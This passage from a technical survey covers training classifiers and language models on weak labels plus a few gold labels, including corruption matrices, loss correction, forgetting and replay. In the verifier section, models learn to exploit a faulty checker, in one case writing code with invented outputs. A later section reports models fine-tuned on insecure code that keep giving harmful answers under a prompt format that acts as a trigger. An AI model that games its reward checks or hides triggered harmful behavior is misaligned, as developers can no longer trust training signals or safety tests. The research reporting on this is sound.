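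Even with enough gold labels for each class, a random gold sample may miss rare kinds of input within a class, as Li and Cai point out. If a kind of input makes up a share p of all inputs, the chance that n gold labels include none of it is (1 − p)^n. For a kind of review that makes up 1% of the total, the chance is 61% with 50 gold labels and 5% with 300. If the sample includes no such reviews, the weak labels are the only evidence about them.

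With thousands of gold labels per class, the best approach depends on whether the developer still has to buy the weak labels. When a fixed budget of $4,097 had to cover both kinds of label, Llama-3 8B did best with gold labels alone, even when a weak label cost only a hundredth as much as a gold one. On Clothing1M, the million weak labels from sellers already existed. Patrini and colleagues had about 3,600 gold images per class, and training first on the sellers' labels with a corrected loss still added about five points.

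## How the answer changes with the kind of label error

Which method a developer needs depends on the kind of errors in the weak labels, not just the error rate. Two sets of film-review labels can both be 30% wrong, yet a classifier trained on one set can be perfect while a classifier trained on the other calls every review negative.

### When a corruption matrix changes the decisions

Let η be the true chance that a review is positive, given its text. Suppose the small model mislabels a share a of positive reviews and a share b of negative ones, whatever the text. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the chance of the weak label "positive" as

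(1 − a)η + b(1 − η)

Suppose the small model mislabels 30% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones. A review with probability η of being positive then gets a positive weak label with probability 0.3 + 0.4η, which is above 0.5 exactly when η is above 0.5. A model that learned these probabilities perfectly would classify every review correctly as more likely positive or negative, so a corruption matrix would not change any of its decisions. If the small model instead mislabels 40% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones, the probability of a positive weak label is 0.2 + 0.4η, which reaches 0.5 only at η = 0.75. An uncorrected model would then classify a review as negative even if it had a 70% chance of being positive.

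With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, each row of this table has an overall error rate of 30%:

| Positive reviews mislabeled | Negative reviews mislabeled | Chance of the weak label "positive" | Reaches one half at | Cutoff that gives the right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.3 + 0.4η | η = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.2 + 0.4η | η = 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 55% | 5% | 0.05 + 0.4η | never | 0.25 |

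In the last row, even a review that is certainly positive gets the label "positive" only 45% of the time, so an uncorrected model never predicts "positive".

Loss correction fixes the second and third rows by building the two error rates into training. Gold fine-tuning could fix them too. The chance of a positive weak label still rises with η, so the model already ranks the reviews correctly and only its cutoff is wrong. In the second row, lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 is equivalent to adding about 0.4 to one parameter, the output layer's bias. Training on gold reviews moves the bias in that direction, because each review changes it in proportion to the model's error. The model gives a clearly positive review a probability of 0.6, an error of 0.4 that raises the bias, and a clearly negative one a probability of 0.2, a smaller error that lowers it.

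Fifty gold reviews give only a rough estimate of the cutoff. The correct cutoff is (1 − a + b)/2, and estimating a and b from 25 reviews each gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.06, more than half the change needed in the second row.

In the second row, the shift changes the decision only for reviews with a true chance between 50% and 75%. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved that if every input has one definite class, the best decisions stay the same whenever the true class is the most likely weak label for each input. If inputs can be ambiguous in any way, the best decisions are guaranteed to stay the same only when the errors favor no class, though the error rate may still vary from one input to another.

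Even when the errors don't favor any class, a developer who needs probabilities must know the error rate. With a model trained on the first row's labels, selecting reviews that are at least 90% likely to be positive requires a cutoff of 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66.

### A labeler that ignores negation

Suppose the small model labels every review without negation correctly and every negated review wrongly. It labels "not a good film" positive and "not bad at all" negative. If a fifth of the reviews are negated, equally often in both classes, the corruption matrix has 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere. A labeler that flips 20% of its labels at random has the same matrix, so we can't learn from the matrix which kinds of reviews are mislabeled.

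Correcting the loss with this matrix leaves the cutoff at one half. It also doesn't protect the negated reviews, because their weak labels are always wrong and the corrected loss is lowest when the model predicts the wrong class with full confidence. Correction does slow the damage. If the pretrained model starts 90% sure of the right class, the size of the wrong label's gradient on the logit falls from 0.9 to about 0.2. Early stopping might preserve some of that benefit, but with enough training the model will repeat the small model's rule.

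This is a limit on learning from weak labels alone. Menon and colleagues require the error rate to be below one half for every input, but here it is 100% on negated reviews. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove that if the weak labels favor the wrong class on a share ε of inputs, no method using only those labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2 in a two-class problem. Negated reviews make up 20% of the inputs here, so the limit is 10%, and a method would have to know which reviews to guess on to reach it. Plain training approaches 20%. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) also derives a minimum error proportional to the noise level. These are worst-case results, so a pretrained model that understands negation could do better.

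Gold labels supply the missing information. Fifty random gold reviews include about ten negated ones, with a 98% chance of at least five. Suppose that after the weak stage the model assigns the wrong class a 95% probability on negated reviews and 5% on the rest. The ten negated gold reviews then contribute 9.5 to the total error and the other 40 contribute only 2, so gold fine-tuning mainly changes how the model handles negation. A gold set with more reviews whose weak and gold labels disagree might work better, as the agreement-ratio test on RoBERTa suggests.

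Hendrycks and colleagues say that GLC can handle some errors that depend on the input because it also trains on the gold examples, though they attribute most of its gains to the matrix. In the film-review case, 2,000 mislabeled reviews would outnumber the ten negated gold reviews throughout training. The developer could repeat the gold examples to give them more influence, as Hendrycks and colleagues did on Clothing1M.

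Reweighting can help more than a single matrix here. If the strong model represents negation, L2R can give the 2,000 mislabeled reviews little or no weight. The model then learns from the 8,000 correct labels and has to rely on its pretraining to classify negated reviews.

Relabeling can also recover those 2,000 labels, because reversing a label that is always wrong gives the correct one. If the small model mislabels all ten negated gold reviews, its error rate on such reviews is above 74% with 95% confidence, so reversing the labels is safe. A separate corruption matrix for negated reviews would also work, but someone would have to think of separating those reviews. An expert who reads the ten disagreements might notice that they all involve negation.

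If the small model instead guessed at random on negated reviews, reversing its labels there would not help, and it would be better to give them no weight.

A patterned error also does more harm when the data change. If 40% of future reviews are negated, a model that has learned the rule will get those reviews wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that confident wrong labels can destabilize training when the training data differ from the data the model is later used on.

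### GLC on labels from a weak classifier

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GLC on labels from a weak classifier as well as on artificial noise. They trained image networks on correct labels for only ten epochs, then used their predictions to label the training images. The resulting labels were 40% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 7% accurate on CIFAR-100. Distillation is the form of relabeling that GLC beat on Clothing1M, which blends a gold-trained network's predictions with the weak labels. The table gives test error in percent:

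| Dataset and gold images | Gold-only | Plain mixing | GLC | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500 (1%) | 62.9 | 28.3 | 26.9 | 60.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 (5%) | 39.6 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 (10%) | 31.3 | 25.9 | 19.2 | 17.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 (5%) | 82.4 | 71.1 | 68.7 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 (10%) | 67.3 | 66.0 | 56.6 | 62.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 12,500 (25%) | 52.2 | 56.9 | 40.8 | 39.7 |

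GLC beat plain mixing throughout, but with 500 gold images on CIFAR-10 its lead was only 1.4 points. Distillation needs a good gold-trained network, so it did badly with few gold images but slightly outperformed GLC with the most. With artificial noise, GLC beat distillation on both datasets at every gold fraction. The results probably changed because the weak classifier's errors depend on the image, which distillation can take into account, unlike GLC's matrix.

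Plain mixing reached 28.3% error even though 60% of the weak labels were wrong, which Hendrycks and colleagues take as a sign that the labels had little bias. Their labeling method explains this. For each image, they divided the classifier's scores by a "temperature" of 5, converted the results to probabilities, and drew a label at random from those probabilities instead of using the top choice. Suppose the right class scores 10 points higher than each of the nine others. Without the division, its probability is 99.96%. Dividing by 5 reduces the lead to 2 points and the probability to 45%, so the label will probably be wrong even though the classifier ranks the right class first.

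Many of the errors therefore come from the random draw, not from the classifier favoring the wrong class. Across many similar images, the right class still appears more often than any other, and a model can learn it without correction. Some patterned errors remain, because the draws favor the wrong class wherever the classifier does. But a small model that labels every film review with its top choice repeats the same mistake on similar reviews. The label errors in the test are thus closer to random noise than to the errors of ordinary weak supervision, so the test gives little reason to expect a matrix to fix a small model's repeated mistakes.

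Hendrycks and colleagues did not run L2R on these labels. With artificial noise, they found GLC better than L2R in every test, but their L2R results look unreliable. On CIFAR-100 with uniform noise, L2R's score (lower is better) worsened from 68.5 to 72.8 as the number of gold images grew fivefold, and L2R was always worse than plain mixing.

### Patterned and random errors at the same rate

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, compared real and random errors directly. They used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions, to label three sets of images, and then made a second set of weak labels by flipping correct ones at random at the same rate. They trained image networks on a plain mixture of gold and weak labels. The scores are AUROC, averaged over the classes where there are several:

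| Images and weak error rate | Gold labels | Gold-only | With BiomedCLIP's labels | With random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue, 27% | 100 | 0.868 | 0.847 | 0.958 |
| Lymph-node tissue, 27% | 1,000 | 0.936 | 0.854 | 0.958 |
| Skin lesions, 21% | 100 | 0.656 | 0.605 | 0.798 |
| Skin lesions, 21% | 1,000 | 0.854 | 0.738 | 0.813 |
| Chest X-rays, 28% | 100 | 0.539 | 0.619 | 0.575 |
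| Chest X-rays, 28% | 1,000 | 0.673 | 0.627 | 0.600 |

The tissue-image task is the most similar to the film-review task because it also has two balanced classes. BiomedCLIP's labels stopped helping at about 100 gold labels, whereas labels with random errors at the same rate still helped at 1,000. So the number of gold labels at which weak labels stop helping depends heavily on the kind of error.

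The skin-lesion labels were unusually crude because Xu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP only to label lesions as malignant or benign, although the task has eight diagnoses. With 1,000 gold labels, two training methods designed to resist noise raised the AUROC on this task by 0.11 to 0.13, roughly as much as BiomedCLIP's labels had lowered it. The methods didn't change the number of gold labels at which weak labels became harmful.

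On the X-rays, BiomedCLIP's errors did less harm than random ones. Each X-ray can have several of 15 labels, and most of the diseases are rare. If a disease appears in 1% of X-rays, flipping 28% of the labels at random leaves only about one positive label in 40 correct. BiomedCLIP judged only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, but that judgment is evidence about nearly every disease.

For two classes, however, BiomedCLIP's labels appeared to be worse than guessing. A model trained mostly on them had an AUROC of 0.459 on "Hernia", slightly below chance, and 0.284 on "No Finding". The second score is probably so low because the researchers applied the same abnormal-or-normal judgment to every class. A corruption matrix could be very useful for "No Finding", because a few gold X-rays would show that the labels are inverted, and correction could reverse them.

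Crowd workers' mistakes seem to be much less harmful than BiomedCLIP's. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues used a version of Wei and colleagues' crowd-sourced CIFAR-10 labels in which 40% are wrong. They fitted an ordinary linear classifier to these labels, using image features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels. The classifier reached 95.7% accuracy without correction or gold labels. They estimate that the noisy labels favored the wrong class on no more than about 4% of images. The estimate is rough because it comes from comparing two trained classifiers, but it suggests that most of the workers' mistakes cancel out across similar images.

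A developer can use gold reviews to check what kind of error the weak labels contain. The developer keeps the gold reviews out of the weak stage, then looks at how the strong model labels the ones the small model mislabeled. If the strong model gets most of them right, the errors were mostly random. If it repeats the small model's errors, it has learned a pattern, and a single matrix is unlikely to help. With about ten such reviews, only a clear result means much. The developer can then use the gold reviews in the gold stage.

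### Bias that more weak data cannot remove

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* analyzes a different kind of patterned error. The strong model's answers come from a mixture of hidden "concepts", such as a helpful persona and an undesirable one, and the target task needs a different mixture. The strong model can already answer well under each concept, so it only has to learn the right proportions, but the weak model's answers have their own bias.

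In this setting, training on weak labels moves the strong model toward a blend of its original answers and the weak labels. Both are biased, so the blend is also wrong, and more examples only bring the model closer to it.

Label refinement instead shows the strong model some weakly labeled examples and asks it to write new answers. The examples help it infer which concept the task calls for, but usually not with certainty. Suppose the task always requires the helpful persona, and the examples raise the probability that the model uses that persona from 50% to 90%. One in ten new answers still comes from the undesirable persona, and collecting more answers does not change that share. The remaining bias can be very small if the weak model's answers clearly distinguish the two personas.

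An experiment with GPT-4o-mini as the strong model showed the same pattern. Training on answers from smaller models taught GPT-4o-mini the desired persona but made it less accurate. Refinement preserved its accuracy but transferred the persona only partly. A third method did well on both by sorting the strong model's own answers into groups and fine-tuning the model on the group most similar to the weak answers.

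The negative results depend on the assumption that the learner never sees a correct answer on the target task. Fine-tuning on gold labels breaks that assumption, and so does using them to relabel the weak data, as in MLC.

### Wrong rewards and wrong reference answers

The same distinction matters when developers train language models to reason by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program called a verifier marks each as right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more likely. A verifier that makes mistakes produces weak labels.

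Let a be the share of right answers that the verifier rejects and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that if these errors are random, they multiply the training signal by 1 − a − b, the determinant of the corruption matrix. As long as this factor is positive, the errors slow training, but it still goes in the right direction.

Patterned errors can change what the model learns. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models on sums with decimal numbers and added specific faults to a perfect verifier:

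- When the verifier rejected right answers that used a common formatting symbol, the model learned to avoid the symbol and then caught up.
- When it accepted answers that were nearly right, progress stalled. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave.
- When it accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model also stopped short of its potential. When the word was "python", the model began to write code with invented outputs, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

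The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides, and so made more errors, caused only a plateau. The error rate also changed as the model learned to trigger the verifier's faults. A corruption matrix estimated before training would soon be out of date, so the developer would have to keep checking new answers against gold labels.

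Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, study the case where the verifier is perfect but the reference answers can be wrong. They distinguish wrong answers that the model never produces, which only waste training effort, from wrong answers that it sometimes produces, which training then reinforces. Their method, Online Label Refinement (OLR), relabels a problem with the model's most common answer only if that answer has become more frequent during training and has consistently been the most common.

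They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 math problems. Before training, it averaged 24.8% on six math benchmarks. These are the averages afterward:

| Reference answers that are wrong | Kind of wrong answer | Without OLR | With OLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Model never produces it | 44.5 | 44.9 |
| 10% | Model sometimes produces it | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 50% | Model never produces it | 36.1 | 44.9 |
| 50% | Model sometimes produces it | 35.5 | 41.9 |
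| 90% | Model never produces it | 36.2 | 37.4 |
| 90% | Model sometimes produces it | 21.7 | 25.1 |

With half of the reference answers wrong, OLR recovered much of the lost performance without any gold labels. A method that kept the examples with the lowest loss did far worse, scoring 18.1% when the wrong reference answers were ones the model sometimes produced. In this kind of training, a low loss often means that the model's answers are all correct or all incorrect, which leaves nothing to learn from. Yang and colleagues also consider corruption matrices unsuitable, because the possible wrong answers do not form a fixed set of classes.

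Their theory explains why relabeling can work, under three assumptions. The model must start out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong reference answer. Learning from correctly labeled problems must also make it better at the mislabeled ones. The share of wrong labels must stay below a limit, which is higher when more of that improvement carries over. If right and wrong labels affect the model equally strongly and half of the improvement carries over, the limit is one third.

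A weak supervisor that makes systematic errors could violate the first two assumptions. Suppose it makes the same mistake on every percentage problem. Correct labels on geometry problems might do little to correct this, while the mislabeled percentage problems would reinforce one another. If the strong model learned this mistake, its most common answer would be wrong and increasingly stable, so OLR would keep it. Yang and colleagues inserted wrong answers at a set rate, so their experiments do not cover this case. A few gold answers to percentage problems would expose the mistake, but OLR does not use any.

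## What gold fine-tuning erases, and methods that combine both approaches

In sequential training, the gold stage has to remove the errors the model learned from the weak labels and keep what was useful in them. It can fail by leaving errors in place or by erasing too much.

### How fast a model forgets wrong labels

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) split a training set in half. They trained a network on the first half until it reproduced every label, then continued training on only the second half. The second-split forgetting time of an example from the first half is the epoch of the second stage after which the network never again predicts the example's original label.

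On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the labels in each half changed at random, the network soon stopped reproducing the wrong labels from the first half but never forgot a large share of the correct ones. Forgetting time separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.74 for the time the network took to learn them. Maini and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on sentences from film reviews. By the third epoch of the second stage, it had forgotten labels such as "negative" for a sentence saying the piece "works brilliantly".

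Their theory, for a linear classifier, explains the difference. A mislabeled example usually belongs to a common group, and the second half contains correctly labeled members of that group. Each update on those members moves the prediction for the mislabeled example toward its true class. An example from a rare group shares almost no features with the second half, so its prediction changes only by chance and the model keeps its label much longer. With unlimited training, the model forgets both kinds of example.

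By the same reasoning, gold reviews mainly correct errors on reviews that resemble them. Ironic gold reviews counteract the small model's literal readings. But if the small model also mislabels reviews written as letters to the director, and the gold set has none, the gold stage has no examples to counteract those errors.

The experiments were easier than the developer's problem because the errors were random and the second half was as large as the first. The developer has only one gold review for every 200 weak ones. Maini and colleagues also note that with a very small learning rate, a large network can learn the second set without forgetting anything from the first.

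A model can also forget labels that are correct. When a network learned to tell horses from airplanes, it quickly forgot airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. Those labels were correct but contradicted the shortcut that a blue background means an airplane. A model could likewise forget correct weak labels on ironic reviews if nearly all the gold reviews are plainly written.

Developers can also combine the two approaches by using forgetting to correct the weak labels. They run the gold stage, delete the weak labels that the model forgets first, and train again. Maini and colleagues tried this on computer-generated images labeled by another model, using real CIFAR-10 images in the second stage. It raised accuracy by up to ten points with one image generator, but by less than two with a more realistic one.

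### Lasting changes to the features

Even if the model stops reproducing a wrong label, its features may still differ from those it would have learned from correct labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, pretrained image networks on ImageNet with up to 30% of the labels changed at random, then adapted them to other datasets. When the test images resembled the ones used for adaptation, networks pretrained with 5% or 10% noise often did slightly better than those pretrained without noise. When the test images differed in kind, such as sketches after adaptation on photographs, any amount of noise hurt performance.

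The harm was greatest when the second stage trained only a new last layer. It was smaller with LoRA and smaller still with full fine-tuning, which nearly removed it for ResNet-50. For the transformer ViT-B-16, a significant gap remained even with full fine-tuning.

To see what had changed, Chen and colleagues put the features of all the images in a dataset into a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. These measure how strongly the features vary along different directions. With pᵢ as σᵢ divided by the sum of all the singular values, they tracked two quantities:

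- The entropy, −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), is high when the features spread over many directions.
- The largest share, p₁, is high when one direction dominates.

Noise raised the entropy and lowered the largest share. For example, singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give an entropy of 0.64 and a largest share of 0.8, while 6, 2 and 2 give 0.95 and 0.6. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the extra directions taken up by fitting wrong labels. A few extra directions help separate classes on familiar data, but the dominant direction becomes less useful on unfamiliar data.

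NMTune, a proposed remedy for the second stage, adds three terms to the loss. One keeps the new features close to the old ones, one reduces the correlation between features, and one increases the largest singular value's share of the sum of the features' singular values. On a large image model pretrained on noisy web data, accuracy on unfamiliar images was 66.9% with a new last layer, 69.5% with a small added network, and 70.5% with the same network and NMTune.

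These networks learned one task in pretraining and another afterward. Sequential training teaches the same task in both stages, so noise may be more harmful there. When Chen and colleagues corrupted only classes related to some of the later tasks, accuracy began to fall at a lower noise level on those tasks than on unrelated ones.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* looks for similar changes inside language models by comparing, layer by layer, models trained on clean and corrupted data for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. Wrong labels generally did far more damage than typing or grammatical errors in the input. They mostly changed the later layers, which hold task-specific information, and hardly affected which words the model attends to. Internal representations shifted even on test examples where the prediction stayed the same, so accuracy alone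 underestimates the effect.

In the one direct test, LoRA did not protect the model from noisy labels. With 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, GPT-2 reached 75.5% accuracy with full fine-tuning and 73.9% with LoRA. The study did not then train on gold labels, so it doesn't show how many of the changes caused by the noise such training could reverse.

### Errors that reappear in the right context

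An error can seem to be gone because the test doesn't trigger it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code. Such training can also make a model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests but still gave harmful answers when the prompt asked for output formatted as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code data.

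An earlier study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found that a small number of correct examples was enough to suppress the harmful behavior, even when they came from a different subject area. It warned that light fine-tuning might not remove every kind of misaligned behavior. The newer result suggests that the suppression may also depend on how the prompt looks.

Insecure code is a different problem from a wrong sentiment label, but sentiment models need similar testing. If the weak reviews came from several websites and the gold reviews from only one, a model could be accurate on the gold reviews and still repeat errors it learned from the weak labels when it classifies reviews from the other websites. The developer should therefore include test reviews from every source of weak data.

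### Replaying data from the first stage

The opposite problem is that gold fine-tuning can erase too much. This happened when *khammoon*, the Thai morpheme segmenter, was fine-tuned on gold labels alone. None of the 1,484 gold sentences mentioned COVID-19, and their labels always split text at hyphens. The model learned to cut "COVID-19" into three pieces, although the corrected weak labels nearly always kept it whole.

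*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that lowering the learning rate reduces forgetting, but that training at a tenth of the rate takes about ten times as many steps to reach the same result. In sequential training, a lower rate may also preserve the errors that the gold stage is supposed to remove.

Another defense against forgetting is replay, which mixes data from the first stage into the second. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted one. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, replay allowed a high learning rate without the forgetting that usually comes with it.

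Replay can even improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained small language models on general web text and then on a little math, code or instruction data. Mixing web text into the second stage helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as much target data. In Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, replay raised web navigation success by up to 4.5% and accuracy on Basque questions by 2%.

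The benefit was largest when the first stage contained none of the target data, and it disappeared when the first stage contained three quarters of that data. In sequential training, the first stage already teaches the target task, so this extra benefit is probably small. Replay also brings the weak labels' errors back into the gold stage, a problem Kotha and Liang did not have.

In *MinerU2.5-Pro*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem by screening the weak labels first. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model converts document pages into structured text. Three existing models labeled a large pool of pages and page elements, and the researchers kept a label for the first stage only if at least two of the models agreed, which gave 65.5 million samples. Experts labeled 192,000 of the samples on which all three disagreed, to serve as gold data.

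The second stage used 3.9 million samples, so only about 5% had expert labels and most of the rest were replayed. The ratio of expert-labeled to replayed samples was 6 to 1 for page layout but 1 to 50 for text recognition, because hard text samples were scarce. The main learning rate was a twentieth of that in the first stage.

The second stage raised the model's overall score on a document benchmark from 94.29 to 95.25. Although the expert labels were all for hard samples, the score rose more on standard pages (1.06 points) than on hard ones (0.74). Wang and colleagues did not run this stage without replay, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from replay. Their screening also accepts any mistake that two models share, and they report that different document models often fail in similar ways on hard pages.

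### Correcting weak labels so that replay is safe

The *khammoon* project corrected its weak labels before replaying them. Its segmenter, which has about one million parameters, learned from 70 million characters of Thai text labeled by a much larger language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, following a written guideline. Qwen often kept common compounds whole when the guideline required a split, and 20 strings accounted for 39% of the boundaries it missed inside Thai text.

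The developers used the 1,484 gold sentences to correct the weak labels in two rounds:

1. They collected strings that occurred at least twice in the gold sentences and always had the same boundaries, then copied those boundaries to every occurrence in the weak data. They also repaired some mistakes in foreign words and symbols. This round added about 558,000 boundaries and removed 116,000.
2. They trained a model on the result, fine-tuned it on the gold sentences and used it to mark the weak data again, changing only boundaries between two Thai letters. This added about 101,000 boundaries and removed 130,000.

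The second round uses sequential training for joint correction. A model trained on weak labels and then gold ones relabels the weak data, and it can correct strings that never appear in the gold sentences.

Correction made almost no difference to the score after gold-only fine-tuning. Its benefit appeared when half of each batch in the gold stage came from the weak data:

| Weak labels | Gold labels only in stage two | Half replayed weak labels | Cost of replay |
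|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.9971 | 0.9928 | 0.0043 |
| Corrected once | 0.9970 | 0.9957 | 0.0013 |
| Corrected twice | 0.9974 | 0.9972 | 0.0002 |

With uncorrected labels, replay left the model about two and a half times as far from a perfect score as gold-only fine-tuning did. After two rounds of correction, replay scored only slightly lower, and the gap was small enough that the developers chose replay.

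The validation score could not show why replay was needed. The validation sentences came from the same source as the gold training sentences, so losing rare patterns would barely affect it. On text from another source, the finished model reached an F1 of 0.992, compared with 0.962 for the same network trained on uncorrected labels without a gold stage. That gap combines the effects of correction, gold fine-tuning and replay. Testing a model fine-tuned only on gold sentences against the same text would have shown how much replay helped.

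The results may not carry over to a large pretrained model, because the segmenter was trained from scratch. Pretraining might already have taught a larger model that "COVID-19" is one unit, and a few gold sentences might not change that. However, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites evidence that forgetting grew worse as language models went from one billion to seven billion parameters. The developers tried a network with 25.6 million parameters, which did no better than the small one, but it was also trained from scratch and wasn't fine-tuned on gold labels. The results also don't show what happens with very little gold data, since the 1,484 sentences contain about 70,000 marked boundaries.

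### Completing the labels, softening the loss and finishing on gold

*Named Entity Recognition with Small Strongly Labeled and Large Weakly Labeled Data* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced NEEDLE, a method that combines relabeling, a modified loss and gold fine-tuning. The main task was to find brands, product types and similar terms in shoppers' search queries. The training data included 187,000 gold queries and 22 million weakly labeled ones. The weak labels came from matching each query against the attributes of the product shoppers clicked most often. About 85% of the marked terms were right, but the labels missed half of the terms.

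After further pretraining on unlabeled queries, NEEDLE works as follows:

1. Train a model on the gold queries and use its predictions to fill in words that the weak labels left unmarked. Leave the existing marks alone.
2. Train on the completed weak labels and the gold labels together, with a noise-aware loss on the weak ones.
3. Fine-tune on the gold labels alone.

If c is the estimated chance that the labels of a weak query are correct and q is the probability that the model gives them, the noise-aware loss is

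−c ln q − (1 − c) ln(1 − q)

This loss is lowest when q, the probability the model gives a query's labels, equals c, the chance that those labels are right. If c is 0.8, training raises q only to 0.8, whereas the ordinary loss would keep pushing it toward 1.

NEEDLE's estimate of c gives almost full trust to wrong weak marks, because it treats the original marks as fully reliable, estimates reliability only for the filled-in words, and caps c at 0.95. In "zelda amiibo", a search for a Nintendo figure, the weak label for the character's name was "color". Both words already had marks, so the completion step and the loss could do little about the mistake.

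The final gold stage corrected this error. Jiang and colleagues explain that the model had already learned from the weak labels that such queries consist of two parts, a description and a product line. Training on gold labels then only had to change the type assigned to the first part, which takes fewer examples than learning the whole pattern.

They removed parts of the method in turn to measure what each contributes. The scores are F1 on the English queries, where training on gold labels alone reached 79.25:

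| Treatment of the weak labels | Before the final gold stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mixing with gold labels | 59.81 | 79.87 |
| Completed labels | 75.99 | 80.21 |
| Completed labels and noise-aware loss | 76.21 | 80.63 |

Correction added 16.4 points before the final stage but only 0.8 after it. Still, it more than doubled the weak labels' gain over gold-only training, from 0.6 points to 1.4. By contrast, L2R and COSINE kept no advantage on RoBERTa once every method had a gold stage. On Clothing1M, the strongest results also came from combining a corrected loss with gold training.

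Giving the weak labels less weight did not make up for omitting the final stage. Plain mixing reached only 70.59 even when each weak query counted a hundredth as much as a gold one. At that weight, 22 million weak queries together still outweigh 187,000 gold ones.

Correction also added 0.55 to 0.86 points after the gold stage on three medical datasets, each with about 5,000 gold training sentences. On the dataset of chemical names, completing the labels lowered F1 from 85.4 to 81.8 before the gold stage but raised the final score from 93.1 to 93.6. On the shopping queries, removing label sequences that made no sense raised F1 by 1.07 points before the gold stage but lowered it by 0.18 afterward. A developer choosing between versions of the weak labels should therefore compare the models after gold fine-tuning.

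Some errors survived gold fine-tuning. On the validation set, NEEDLE corrected 454 terms that the initial model, trained on gold queries, had mislabeled, but it also introduced 311 new errors. Among terms that also appeared in the weak labels, it corrected 171 and introduced 93 new errors. Chance differences between training runs probably explain some of these changes, but the weak labels seem to have caused some errors, though fewer than they fixed.

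Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of gold training queries:

| Gold training queries | Gold labels only | NEEDLE |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,900 | 69.6 | 71.9 |
| About 19,000 | 72.7 | 76.2 |
| About 37,000 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
| About 94,000 | 77.4 | 79.2 |
| 187,000 | 79.3 | 80.6 |

With half the gold queries, NEEDLE almost matched gold-only training on the full set. The gain was largest with about 19,000 queries. It may have been smaller with 1,900 because the model that completes the weak labels had too few gold examples to learn from. Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of the method only with the full gold set, so it is unclear whether correction matters more when gold labels are scarce.
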